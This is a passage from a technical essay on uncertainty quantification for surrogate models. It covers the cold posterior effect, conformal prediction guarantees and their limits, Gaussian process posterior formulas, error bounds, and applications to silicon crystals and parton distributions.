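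One explanation is that the likelihood is misspecified. Curated datasets often contain only images whose labels are clear. If three people independently agreed on each label, each label should count as three observations. The likelihood should then be cubed, which sharpens the posterior much as $T = 1/3$ would. Data augmentation, which trains on shifted or mirrored copies of each image, also makes the number of observations unclear. Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of the effect in their experiments to augmentation. However, a 2022 study by Nabarro and colleagues found that the effect can persist even when the model handles augmentation in a principled way.

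A second explanation is that the prior is poorly chosen. Fortuin and colleagues reported in 2022 that priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian can improve predictions and weaken the effect.

The approximation itself can also be responsible. In the two-weight example above, the mean-field variance at $(1, 1)$ is about twice the exact one, so a temperature of 0.50 corrects it even though the prior and the likelihood are both right. At $(1, -1)$, the temperature would have to be 101. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on real regression data. The best temperature was below 1 for inputs like the training data and always higher, often above 1, for inputs unlike them. An engineer who tunes the temperature on held-out runs from the usual range would therefore shrink error bars that are already too narrow outside that range.

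*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared the last two explanations directly. The study combined seven approximate methods with four priors on three image datasets, without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. Changing the prior made little difference, while changing the method made a large one. Mean-field inference showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, and ensembles whose members repel each other during training showed a weak one or none. These results do not rule out the prior as a cause, because the study tested only simple priors with fixed settings, and Fortuin's earlier result came from more accurate sampling, where changing the prior may be more likely to affect the predictions.

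### What exact sampling would leave open

The result from an exact sampler would not depend on the random seed, but it would still depend on the modeller's assumptions. The usual prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution, mainly for convenience, and it is hard to tell what this implies about the network's function. For the straight line fitted to a single point, doubling the prior's width doubles the error bar at $x = 3$, and we cannot tell from the observation which width is right.

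In a follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues traced such poor results on corrupted images to inputs that never vary in training. Suppose a pixel in the corner is black, with value zero, in every training image. The weights on that pixel have no effect on the training predictions, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with a weight penalty pushes them towards zero. If a corrupted image has a non-zero value at that pixel, the ordinary network almost ignores it, while each sampled network's output changes by a random amount. The sampler is working correctly, and the error comes from a prior that allows large weights on a pixel that was always black in training.

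The likelihood is an assumption too. Suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high and has random noise with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, but the likelihood accounts only for the noise. After 10,000 readings at one setting, the exact posterior for the temperature has a standard deviation of about 0.05 degrees, but its centre is about 2 degrees too high, an error 40 times as large. Held-out readings from the same thermometer would fit the model, so only a second instrument would reveal the error.

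## Can intervals be guaranteed without analysing the training?

Conformal prediction measures a trained model's errors on data held out from training and uses those errors to set the width of its intervals. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the method in a 2005 book. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, stresses that the method needs no assumptions about the model. Non-convex training therefore does not affect its guarantee.

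### The split conformal method

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. For regression and a target coverage of $1-\delta$, it has five steps:

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ examples.
2. Train a network $\hat f$ on the training set, with any optimiser and any seed, and then leave it unchanged.
3. Compute a score for each calibration example, here the absolute error $s_i = |y_i - \hat f(x_i)|$.
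4. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the $k$th smallest, where $k = (n+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up to a whole number.
5. For a new input $x_*$, report the interval $\hat f(x_*) \pm \hat q$.

With 99 calibration points and a 90% target, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the half-width is the 90th smallest absolute error. Suppose that error is 6 degrees for the reactor surrogate. If a design's predicted peak temperature is 30 degrees below the safety limit, its interval runs from 24 to 36 degrees below the limit. If $k$ exceeds $n$, the interval has to be infinitely wide, so a 90% target needs at least 9 calibration points and a 99% target at least 99.

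The calibration set has to be separate from the training data because the network is fitted to that data. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, warn that intervals based on training errors can have far too little coverage.

The guarantee, for any number of calibration points, is

$$1-\delta \;\le\; P\big(y_* \in C(x_*)\big) \;\le\; 1-\delta+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

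Both bounds require the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The upper bound also requires that no two scores are equal.

In the proof, the trained network is a fixed function that scores both the 99 calibration examples and the new one. These 100 examples are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true value exactly when the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is 90 or lower. This has probability 90/100. The argument does not depend on how the network got its weights, so it holds for every seed and every minimum.

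### What a bad minimum costs

In the sine example, training can end at the right weight, $w = 1$, or at the wrong one, $w = 1 + 2\pi$. Suppose we calibrate each fit on many new measurements at inputs spread evenly between 1 and 10. The 90% interval is about ±0.16 for the right weight and about ±1.7 for the wrong one. Both have 90% coverage, but the second is nearly useless for a function that ranges from −1 to 1.

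Non-convexity therefore affects the width of the interval. Lei and colleagues prove that the width of a split conformal interval approaches the best constant width for the given fitting method, provided that the fitted function converges to a fixed function as the data grow. If that function is also the true one, and the noise is symmetric and independent of the input, the interval approaches the shortest one possible. A network may not converge to a fixed function if training it with different random seeds can produce different functions.

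Splitting withholds the calibration examples from training, where they could have improved the fit. Full conformal prediction avoids the split. For each candidate value $y$ at the new input $x_*$, it adds $(x_*, y)$ to the data, retrains, and keeps $y$ if its error is not unusually large compared with the errors on the other examples. The intervals are generally narrower than those from splitting, according to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), but testing 100 candidate values takes 100 training runs for a single prediction.

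Full conformal prediction also depends on how the network is trained. Its coverage proof requires an algorithm that treats all examples alike, regardless of position. SGD visits the examples in an order set by the seed, so with a fixed seed an example's position can affect the fit. *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (2026) shows that coverage still holds if each run draws its randomness independently, but can break if runs share a seed, as they often do for reproducibility. Fixing only the starting weights and redrawing the data order for each run preserves coverage.

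### Intervals that vary with the input

A constant half-width is often too wide for easy inputs and too narrow for hard ones. The usual remedy is to divide each error by an uncertainty estimate $u(x)$ from the model:

$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \hat f(x_i)|}{u(x_i)}, \qquad C(x_*) = \hat f(x_*) \pm \hat q\,u(x_*).$$

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) lists several choices for $u$, including the spread of predictions across an ensemble or under dropout. The guarantee holds for all of them, but the intervals are only as informative as $u$.

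Suppose half of all reactor designs are easy, with errors of standard deviation 1 degree, and half are hard, with errors of standard deviation 4 degrees. With Gaussian errors and plenty of calibration data, 90% intervals come out as follows:

| $u(x)$ for easy and hard designs | Half-width, easy | Half-width, hard | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.1 | 5.1 | nearly 100% | 80% |
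| 1 and 4 (correct) | 1.6 | 6.6 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 and 0.4 (ten times too small) | 1.6 | 6.6 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 and 1 (reversed) | 20.5 | 5.1 | nearly 100% | 80% |

Calibration fully corrects an ensemble that is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, but it cannot correct one whose intervals are narrow where its errors are large. Average coverage is 90% in all four rows despite this difference.

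Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression where possible. The network learns the 5% and 95% quantiles of the output directly, and the calibration step moves both by the same amount. But *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) points out that standard scores mainly capture aleatoric uncertainty, so the intervals can be misleadingly narrow where training data are scarce. It proposes adding an epistemic term to the score, and *CREDO* (2026) splits the width into aleatoric, epistemic and calibration parts. Any epistemic term has to come from a model, so the problems of the earlier sections return. The intervals also still depend on training, since *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that their widths varied from run to run when the model behind $u(x)$ was retrained.

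### Where the guarantee stops

Because coverage is an average over inputs, a 90% guarantee allows much lower coverage for some of them. As a partial remedy, Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating separately for each group chosen in advance, if each has enough calibration data. But *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no method can guarantee useful coverage at every input without further assumptions.

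The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. With 99 calibration points, the coverage from a single set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 points, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%, but many surrogate projects cannot run that many simulations in total. Small calibration sets also make the interval widths unstable, even when the model is well trained, according to *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (2026).

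A change in conditions is more serious. Suppose we calibrate the wrong sine fit on new measurements taken only at whole numbers. It fits those well, so its 90% interval is about ±0.16. At $x = 0.5$ the interval is $-0.479 \pm 0.16$, while the true value is $+0.479$. The same problem arises when an engineer calibrates a surrogate on randomly chosen designs and then uses it to search for the best design, since the search may lead to designs unlike most of those used for calibration.

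If only the mix of inputs changes, and we know how, we can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration points that are more typical of the new mix. This cannot help where there are no calibration points. If the change is small but unknown, a theorem shows that coverage falls by at most about $2d$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). For example, a shift of $d = 0.05$ could reduce 90% coverage to 80%.

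Finally, the interval does not show where the error comes from. A half-width of 6 degrees could be due to noisy measurements, too few simulations or an unlucky seed, but only too few simulations is a reason to run more. The interval also does not account for an error shared by all the data, like that of the biased thermometer in the previous section.

### Rescaling without a guarantee

A simpler relative of conformal prediction keeps the model's predictive distribution and multiplies every standard deviation by one factor $c$, chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out data. For Gaussian predictions the best value is

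$$c^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i - \hat\mu_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2}.$$

The overconfident surrogate in the first section had errors with a standard deviation of 2 and a stated $\hat\sigma$ of 0.5, so $c = 4$ corrects it. Temperature scaling is a similar method for classifiers, which uses a single number to make all the predicted probabilities more or less extreme.

Rescaling assumes that the error distribution has the shape the model predicts. For example, a surrogate's predicted standard deviation might be $\hat\sigma = 1$ everywhere, while its errors have standard deviation 1 for 95% of designs and 10 for the rest. The formula then gives $c = 2.4$. The rescaled 90% interval is ±4.0 and contains the true value 97% of the time, although ±1.9 would be enough for 90% coverage. The rescaled 99% interval is ±6.3 and also contains the true value only 97% of the time; 99% coverage needs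 ±12.8. Conformal prediction would find both correct widths, given enough calibration data.

Rescaling leaves a full, smooth distribution, which some uses require. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) compares rescaling with a conformal method for Gaussian processes (GPs), whose predictive variance comes from a formula. The conformal version guarantees coverage, but its distribution rises in steps, which makes it awkward to use with standard algorithms for choosing the next simulation. The rescaling version fits a smooth family of distributions to the scaled errors.

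Gillis and Trappenberg say that rescaling takes almost no extra computation and is effective on data like the calibration set. However, it does not enable a model to detect inputs unlike its training data, and a rescaled model can still make wrong predictions with high confidence after the data distribution shifts.

### A test on silicon crystals

GPs can need calibration as much as networks do. A GP's own intervals are reliable only when its assumptions about smoothness and noise match the data, but conformal calibration can correct systematic errors. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025), a study aimed at high-energy physics, illustrates this on synthetic data. Fisher and colleagues applied conformal calibration to a GP on a harder problem, predicting many related properties of silicon crystals from a small set of quantum-mechanical calculations.

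The first experiment used 200 arrangements of atoms to train the GP, another 120 for calibration and 80 for testing. For each arrangement, the GP predicted the total energy and the force on every atom in three directions, which came to between 49 and 385 numbers per arrangement. Separate intervals, based on the scaled score above, reached their target coverage for individual numbers. But such intervals seldom contain all the numbers at once. If errors were independent, 49 separate 90% intervals would all contain the true values only 0.6% of the time.

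Fisher and colleagues therefore also computed one score for the whole list of predictions,

$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\,(y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)},$$

where $d$ is the number of predictions, $\mu$ holds the predicted values and $\Sigma$ the GP's estimates of how their errors vary together. The result is an ellipsoid that contains the whole list at the target rate, and it did so in the test.

The correlations matter most when a result depends on a difference. For example, the energy needed to remove one atom from a crystal is roughly the difference between two large energies. If the errors in both have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.95, the error in their difference has standard deviation 0.32. In this experiment, a score that used the correlations gave intervals with coverage above the target. The standard alternative, which ignores correlations and widens each interval to compensate,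 gave intervals up to 2.3 times as wide.

The most demanding test was on the elastic constants, which describe how a crystal resists deformation. One method calculates them from the predicted energies of 24 slightly deformed crystals. The ellipsoids reached their target coverage for the three distinct constants. The widened separate intervals fell short at the higher targets, partly because there was too little calibration data. For 90% joint coverage, each of the 24 intervals needs a coverage level of about 99.6%, which requires at least 239 calibration points, but only 100 were available.

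I would not read too much into the ellipsoids' success here. The median error in one of the three constants was more than twice its true value, so the sets must have been wide to contain it. Fisher and colleagues also think that two departures from the theory partly cancelled out:

- Each test case used 24 versions of one crystal, but calibrating in the same way would have been expensive, so they grouped 24 unrelated crystals at random. The test errors were probably more correlated than the calibration errors, which tends to make coverage too high.
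- The calibration measured errors in the energies, but not the errors added afterwards by the approximate calculation of the elastic constants. This tends to make coverage too low.

When they repeated the test with smaller deformations, the median errors in all three constants fell, but coverage dropped below the guaranteed level. The guarantee applies to the calibrated quantity, but it can fail for values derived from that quantity through a long chain of calculations.

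### What remains of the non-convexity argument

Conformal prediction can give a network valid intervals even when nobody knows whether training found the best weights, so the strong form of the argument, that this is impossible, is false. The objection is much weaker for a surrogate with enough spare simulations and a stable range of use. The deep ensembles and Bayesian approximations from earlier sections can supply $u(x)$, and the calibration set corrects its overall scale.

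Networks trained from different seeds can still give valid intervals that don't overlap. If two networks each have 90% coverage, both intervals contain the truth for at least 80% of inputs. For up to 20% of inputs the intervals may not overlap, and the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either one. Calibrating ten seeds and keeping the network with the narrowest intervals invalidates the exact guarantee, because the choice depends on the calibration errors. Recalibrating the chosen network on fresh data would restore it.

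The weaker form of the argument concerns inputs unlike the calibration data, where an interval's reliability depends on how $u(x)$ grows with distance from the data. For an ensemble, that growth depends on starting weights and training choices that nobody selected with that growth in mind.

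## What does a Gaussian process offer that a trained network does not?

With a Gaussian process, the modeller decides in advance how fast uncertainty should grow away from the data, and a formula then gives the uncertainty. The idea of replacing a network with one came out of Bayesian research on networks in the 1990s. Early network researchers had chosen to optimise a network's weights. The tutorial *Gaussian Processes* describes how Radford Neal, inspired by David MacKay, revisited that choice in a 1994 thesis. Neal also found that many networks with random weights become Gaussian processes as the number of hidden neurons goes to infinity.

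Williams and Rasmussen (1995), in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, drew the practical conclusion. A simple prior over weights implies a complicated prior over functions, so they put the prior on the functions directly, and prediction became a matter of exact matrix operations once the hyperparameters were fixed. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, then derived the kernels for two kinds of infinitely wide network and noted the paradox that these may be easier to compute with than finite ones. In 1997 MacKay asked whether Gaussian processes could replace supervised neural networks altogether. (Geostatisticians already used the same regression method under the name kriging.)

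### From a prior over functions to a prediction

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Whichever finite set of inputs one picks, the function's values there are jointly Gaussian. Two ingredients specify it completely: a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel

$$k(x, x') = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, $k(x,x') = v\exp\!\big(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2\big)$, with variance $v$ and length scale $\ell$. If $\ell = 1$, the values of $f$ at two inputs that are 1 apart have correlation 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3.

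Now suppose we have $N$ observations $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$ with independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, and $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between those inputs and a new input $x_*$. Before anyone looks at the data, the observations and the unknown value are jointly Gaussian:

$$\begin{pmatrix} y \\ f(x_*) \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\; \begin{pmatrix} K + \sigma^2 I & k_* \\ k_*^\top & k(x_*,x_*) \end{pmatrix}\right).$$

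To condition on $y$, subtract from $f(x_*)$ the weighted sum $w^\top y$ with $w = (K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_*$. The remainder has zero covariance with the data, since

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(x_*) - w^\top y,\; y\big) = k_*^\top - w^\top(K+\sigma^2 I) = 0.$$

Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the data carry no information about the remainder. Its variance is all the uncertainty that is left. The posterior at $x_*$ is therefore Gaussian, with mean and variance

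$$m(x_*) = k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

For the error bar on a new measurement, as opposed to the function itself, add $\sigma^2$.

Take the kernel above with $v = \ell = 1$, a noise variance of 0.01, and two observations, 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. Then

$$K + \sigma^2 I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.607 \\ 0.607 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

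and the formulas give:

| Input | Weight on the observation at 0 | Weight on the observation at 1 | Prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The error bar is small between the observations. At $x=3$, the nearer observation has a correlation of only 0.14 with the unknown value, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the prior.

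The formula for $s^2$ does not contain the observed values. Salatovic, Teckentrup and Krumscheid (2026), in *Multilevel Gaussian Processes with Applications to Inverse Problems*, stress that the posterior covariance depends only on the kernel and the input locations. An engineer can therefore calculate the error bars for a planned set of simulations before running any of them. The drawback is that a surprising result does not widen the error bars. If the second observation had been 100 instead of 1, the standard deviation at $x=0.5$ would still be 0.19.

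### What a fixed kernel makes calculable

The GP's mean is also the solution of a training problem. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^N \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert f\rVert_k^2,$$

where the norm $\lVert f\rVert_k$ measures how large and rough $f$ is by the kernel's standards. For a sum of kernel functions, $f = \sum_i c_i\,k(\cdot, z_i)$, its square is $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\,k(z_i, z_j)$. This looks like the regularised loss of a network, but it is a bowl with one lowest point, and solving a linear system finds that point. Two people with the same kernel and data get the same prediction and the same error bar, apart from rounding errors, which can matter when two training inputs almost coincide. Procedural uncertainty is zero.

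The sine example from earlier shows how the second mode disappears. With measurements of $\sin(x)$ at the whole numbers from 1 to 10, a slow wave and a fast wave fitted equally well. A GP with the kernel above gives a single answer close to the slow wave, because the kernel assigns waves of the fast frequency about 200 billion times less prior variance than waves of the slow one. The data do not rule out the fast wave. If it were the truth, the GP would predict about −0.7 at $x = 5.5$ with a standard deviation below 0.2, but the correct value would be +0.7. A suitable prior on the sine model's weight would have had the same effect, but with the GP the assumption is explicit in the kernel and there is no search that can get stuck.

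The formula also gives the covariances between predictions, which were important for the silicon crystals. In the two-point example, the predictions at $x = 3$ and $x = 3.1$ each have a standard deviation of 0.99, but their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.10. An ensemble of five networks also gives covariances, but its covariance matrix has rank at most four, so with more than four predictions it assigns zero uncertainty to some linear combinations of them.

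Many measurements don't observe the function itself. A detector may record an average or an integral of it, and a linear operation on a GP gives another Gaussian. If the data are $y = Hf + \varepsilon$, where $f$ now holds the function's values on a grid, $H$ is a known matrix and the noise has covariance $C$, then

$$m(x_*) = k_*^\top H^\top\big(HKH^\top + C\big)^{-1}y,$$

and the variance changes in the same way. Suppose that in the two-point example we only know the average of $f(0)$ and $f(1)$, measured as 0.5 with noise variance 0.01. The standard deviation at $x = 0.5$ is then 0.21, hardly worse than with two separate observations. At $x=0$ it rises from 0.10 to 0.45, because many pairs of values have the same average. Candido, Del Debbio and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes for the Determination of Parton Distribution Functions*, base their method on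 this formula.

All of this holds for given hyperparameters. Choosing them from data is a separate problem, generally without a closed-form solution.

### A bound on the error

If $f$ really were a random draw from the GP, its 90% intervals would contain the truth 90% of the time. Nature does not draw functions from a kernel, so a guarantee for one fixed function is more useful. Stuart and Teckentrup (2016), in *Posterior Consistency for Gaussian Process Approximations of Bayesian Posterior Distributions*, prove an identity that supplies one for noise-free data: the posterior standard deviation at $x$ equals the largest error that the GP can make there on any function of norm 1. By scaling,

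$$|f(x) - m(x)| \;\le\; \lVert f\rVert_k\, s(x).$$

The proof is short. The norm comes with an inner product, for which $\langle f, k(\cdot,x)\rangle = f(x)$. The GP's prediction is a weighted sum of the values $f(x_i)$, so its error can be written as

$$f(x) - m(x) = \Big\langle f,\; k(\cdot,x) - \sum_i w_i\, k(\cdot,x_i)\Big\rangle.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\lVert f\rVert_k$ times the norm of the second function, and multiplying out the square of that norm gives $s^2(x)$.

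The bound requires a kernel fixed in advance, noise-free data, and a function with finite norm $\lVert f\rVert_k$. If the data have independent Gaussian noise of known variance, the same algebra gives a slightly weaker bound. The noise adds a random error to the prediction with standard deviation at most $s(x)$, so at any one input chosen beforehand, the total error is below $(\lVert f\rVert_k + 1.96)\,s(x)$ with at least 95% probability.

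Using the bound requires knowing the true function's norm, but the data give only a lower limit for it. Suppose the true function is a bump centred at 3, $f(x) = 2\exp\!\big(-(x-3)^2/2\big)$, which has norm 2, and we measure it exactly at $x=0$ and $x=1$. The GP predicts 0.05 at the top of the bump, where the true value is 2. The error of 1.95 is just inside the bound of $2 \times 0.987 = 1.97$. But the GP's fit, which is the function of smallest norm that passes through both points, has a norm of 0.32. Using that as an estimate of the true norm would make the bound six times too small, and the data would not reveal the mistake because neither measurement is near the bump.

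The bound also does not apply to typical draws from the GP. For Matérn kernels, a family whose parameter $\nu$ sets the smoothness, a function of $d$ inputs needs about $\nu + d/2$ square-integrable derivatives to have a finite norm. Salatovic and colleagues point out that random draws from the same GP have $d/2$ fewer, and their norm is almost surely infinite. The Bayesian 90% and the worst-case bound therefore apply to different sets of functions.

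### How fast the error shrinks

Summed up over all inputs, the error depends on how well the training inputs cover the domain. The fill distance $h$ is the radius of the largest ball that contains no training input, and for $N$ evenly spread inputs it shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$. If the kernel's function space has smoothness $\tau = \nu + d/2$ and the true function has smoothness $\tau_f$, greater than $d/2$, then for such inputs

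$$\lVert f - m\rVert_{L^2} \;\le\; C\,N^{-\min(\tau,\,\tau_f)/d}.$$

Salatovic and colleagues use this version, which assumes noise-free data and a fixed length scale and smoothness. It still holds when the kernel is smoother than the true function, provided the inputs are evenly spread. *Convergence of Gaussian Process Regression with Estimated Hyper-parameters* (2019) extends such rates to hyperparameters estimated from the data.

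For a function with four derivatives and a sufficiently smooth kernel, a GP's error falls as $N^{-4/d}$, where $N$ is the number of simulations and $d$ the number of inputs. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 3 times as many simulations with two inputs, 10 times as many with four, and 56 times as many with seven. If the function is smooth enough and the input points and hyperparameters are well chosen, no algorithm that uses the same number of function values can achieve a better rate. The limit therefore also applies to networks trained on the same simulations, unless they can exploit structure beyond smoothness.

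Salatovic and colleagues also show that if one estimates the kernel's overall variance from the data, the error bar (the posterior standard deviation) shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-\min(\tau,\tau_f)/d}$, the same rate as the upper bound on the error. Because both results are upper bounds, they do not prove that the error bar stays as large as the error.

Most of this theory is for Bayesian inverse problems, in which researchers infer a simulation's unknown parameters $\theta$ from noisy measurements $y = G(\theta) + \eta$, where $G$ is the simulation and $\eta$ the noise. Sampling the posterior for $\theta$ can take millions of evaluations of $G$, so researchers replace $G$ with a surrogate and need to know how much this distorts the posterior. They usually measure the distortion by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.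 At a distance of 0.01, the probability of any event, such as a parameter exceeding a threshold, is off by at most 0.014.

*Approximation of Bayesian Inverse Problems for PDEs* (2009) showed that, under suitable conditions, the posterior converges as fast as the approximation to the simulation does. For a GP surrogate that uses only its mean, Stuart and Teckentrup obtain

$$d_{\text{Hell}} \;\le\; C\,h^{\nu + d/2}, \qquad \text{or}\quad C\,N^{-(\nu/d + 1/2)} \;\text{ for evenly spread inputs.}$$

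With $\nu = 5/2$, the distance falls as $N^{-1.75}$ for two parameters and as $N^{-1}$ for five. The theorem assumes that the parameters lie in a bounded region and that $G$ has $\nu + d/2$ derivatives.

The theorem's rate is more informative than its constant, because the proof divides by a normalising constant for which it has only a crude lower limit. If the model's output at some allowed parameter value misses the measurements by ten noise standard deviations, that limit is $e^{-50}$, so an engineer cannot use the theorem to show that 200 simulations are enough. *Introduction To Gaussian Process Regression In Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2023) improves on this by weighting the surrogate's error by the posterior, so that errors at implausible parameter values contribute little.

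With few simulations, the GP's error bar matters as much as its mean. *Gaussian processes for Bayesian inverse problems associated with linear partial differential equations* (Bai, Teckentrup and Zygalakis, 2023) adds the surrogate's variance to the measurement noise variance in the likelihood. Suppose a thermometer with a noise standard deviation of 1 degree reads 849, and for some $\theta$ the surrogate predicts 852 with a standard deviation of 3. If the likelihood uses only the surrogate's mean, that $\theta$ is three standard deviations from the data and nearly ruled out. With the combined standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+9} \approx 3.2$, it remains plausible. Including the surrogate's variance widens the approximate posterior, which then narrows as further simulations reduce that variance.

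### Is there a matching result for networks?

Jimenez-Beltran, Vergari and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Surrogates with Uncertainty Quantification for Inverse Problems*, looked for one to support DeepGaLA, their network surrogate with a last-layer Laplace approximation. There is a theorem about which networks exist. For a sufficiently regular function of $d$ parameters, some ReLU network with roughly $M$ weights has an error of at most

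$$C_1\exp\!\big(-C_2\,M^{1/(2d+7)}/\sqrt{2}\big).$$

This is faster than any power of $M$, but $M$ is the number of weights, not simulations, and nobody knows how to train a network that attains the rate. GP error can also fall exponentially as the fill distance shrinks, if the kernel is squared-exponential and the function lies in that kernel's very restrictive space. They know of no theory for the error bar, not even a proof that DeepGaLA's variance goes to zero as the network grows. They conclude that network surrogates, unlike GP surrogates, come with no clear guarantee of convergence to the true posterior.

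One of their experiments shows what can happen without such a guarantee. They tested DeepGaLA on an inverse problem with two parameters by proposing values from the surrogate's posterior and measuring how many were accepted when checked with an accurate solver. The acceptance rate was 99% with 7,000 training points and 97% with 30,000, and they suggest that the network trained less well on the larger set. The drop is small, and the surrogate was excellent both times, but the optimisation error described in the first section can outweigh the benefit of four times as much data. A GP with a fixed kernel has no optimisation error.

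The random-feature models and polynomial surrogates discussed earlier share this advantage with GPs. They have error guarantees because their training is also a linear least-squares problem. The advantage belongs to methods whose fit has a closed-form solution, and among these, GPs are the ones that provide a full posterior over functions.

### The case made in physics

To interpret collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, physicists need to know how a proton's constituents share its momentum. Several groups fit the functions that describe this, called parton distributions, using different methods. Candido and colleagues note that in recent measurements of the strong coupling and the W boson's mass, switching from one group's functions to another's changed the result by more than the stated uncertainty. The fits could be incompatible, or the uncertainty could be missing a source of error,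 for which the fitting method is an obvious candidate. They argue for GPs because the prior contains every assumption about the function explicitly, and each part of the final uncertainty has a mathematical definition. They concede that the prior still introduces a bias, which must be studied like any other.

In *Gaussian Processes for Inferring Parton Distributions*, Cahuana Medrano, Dutrieux and colleagues (2025) argue that a GP keeps the whole space of functions and only makes some of them less probable. A traditional fit assumes a formula such as $q(x) = A\,x^\alpha(1-x)^\beta$ and adjusts its three parameters, which in Bayesian terms is a prior that gives zero probability to every function outside that family. They describe neural-network fits in the same way. In their tests on synthetic data, many quite different GP set-ups recovered the true function with error bars that were right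 or too wide. I think the distinction between zero and low probability is real but easy to overstate. For example, a prior can make a fast wave 200 billion times less likely than a slow one without excluding it, but no realistic dataset sampled at whole numbers would make the fast wave plausible again.

The exact formulas also do not apply to every analysis in the field. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* uses GPs as a reference for a single parton distribution, which a linear map relates to 248 data points. A complete analysis fits seven or eight functions to about 5,000 data points, and in proton–proton collisions the predictions depend on products of two of these functions, so the posterior is no longer Gaussian. *A linear PDF model for Bayesian inference* (Costantini, Mantani and colleagues, 2025) calls the GP approach promising and shares its aim of an explicit prior.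 Because Bayesian methods require so much computation at full scale, however, it uses a different linear model, a weighted sum of a few basis functions. The basis is built by generating a large set of functions from neural networks and keeping the main directions in which they vary.

Linearity plays much the same role in work on PDEs. If the unknown solution $u$ is a GP and the equation $\mathcal{L}u = g$ is linear, then $u$ and $\mathcal{L}u$ are jointly Gaussian, so one can condition on known values of $g$ as if they were measurements, without running the solver. Bai and colleagues use this to build the equation into the kernel. They argue that convergence theorems have little bearing on the usual situation, in which a project can run only a few simulations, and that the choice of prior is then crucial. In their experiments, priors that included the equation gave better results than standard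 ones.

Non-linear equations do not have this closed form. Some methods instead require the GP to satisfy the equation at a finite set of points, and return the most probable function that does. Their convergence guarantees hold only if the solution is smooth enough to belong to the kernel's function space. *Solving Roughly Forced Nonlinear PDEs via Misspecified Kernel Methods and Neural Networks* (Baptista, Calvello and colleagues, 2025) builds on these methods and extends the guarantees to equations with rough forcing, such as random noise, whose solutions are not that smooth. However, finding the most probable function under non-linear constraints is again an optimisation problem, and it may not be convex.

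## Where is a Gaussian process's own uncertainty incomplete?

A GP's error bar is exact only when the kernel and its hyperparameters are fixed. In practice, the modeller picks a kernel from a short list and estimates the length scale, variance and noise level from the same data the GP uses for prediction. The posterior is calculated as if those estimates were correct, so the error bar leaves out the possibility that they are wrong.

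### Fit against complexity

The usual way to choose hyperparameters $\theta$ is to maximise the marginal likelihood. Under the GP, the $N$ observations $y$ are jointly Gaussian with covariance $K_\theta + \sigma^2 I$, so the logarithm of their probability density is

$$\log p(y\mid\theta) = -\tfrac12\, y^\top (K_\theta+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y \;-\; \tfrac12\log\det(K_\theta+\sigma^2 I) \;-\; \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

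Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, labels the left-hand term of the log marginal likelihood data fit and the middle term a complexity penalty. The fit term is very negative when the observations would be surprising under the chosen kernel. The determinant in the penalty measures how wide a range of datasets is plausible under the GP. A kernel that allows very wiggly functions spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so each one gets less. Maximising the log marginal likelihood therefore guards against overfitting without held-out data.

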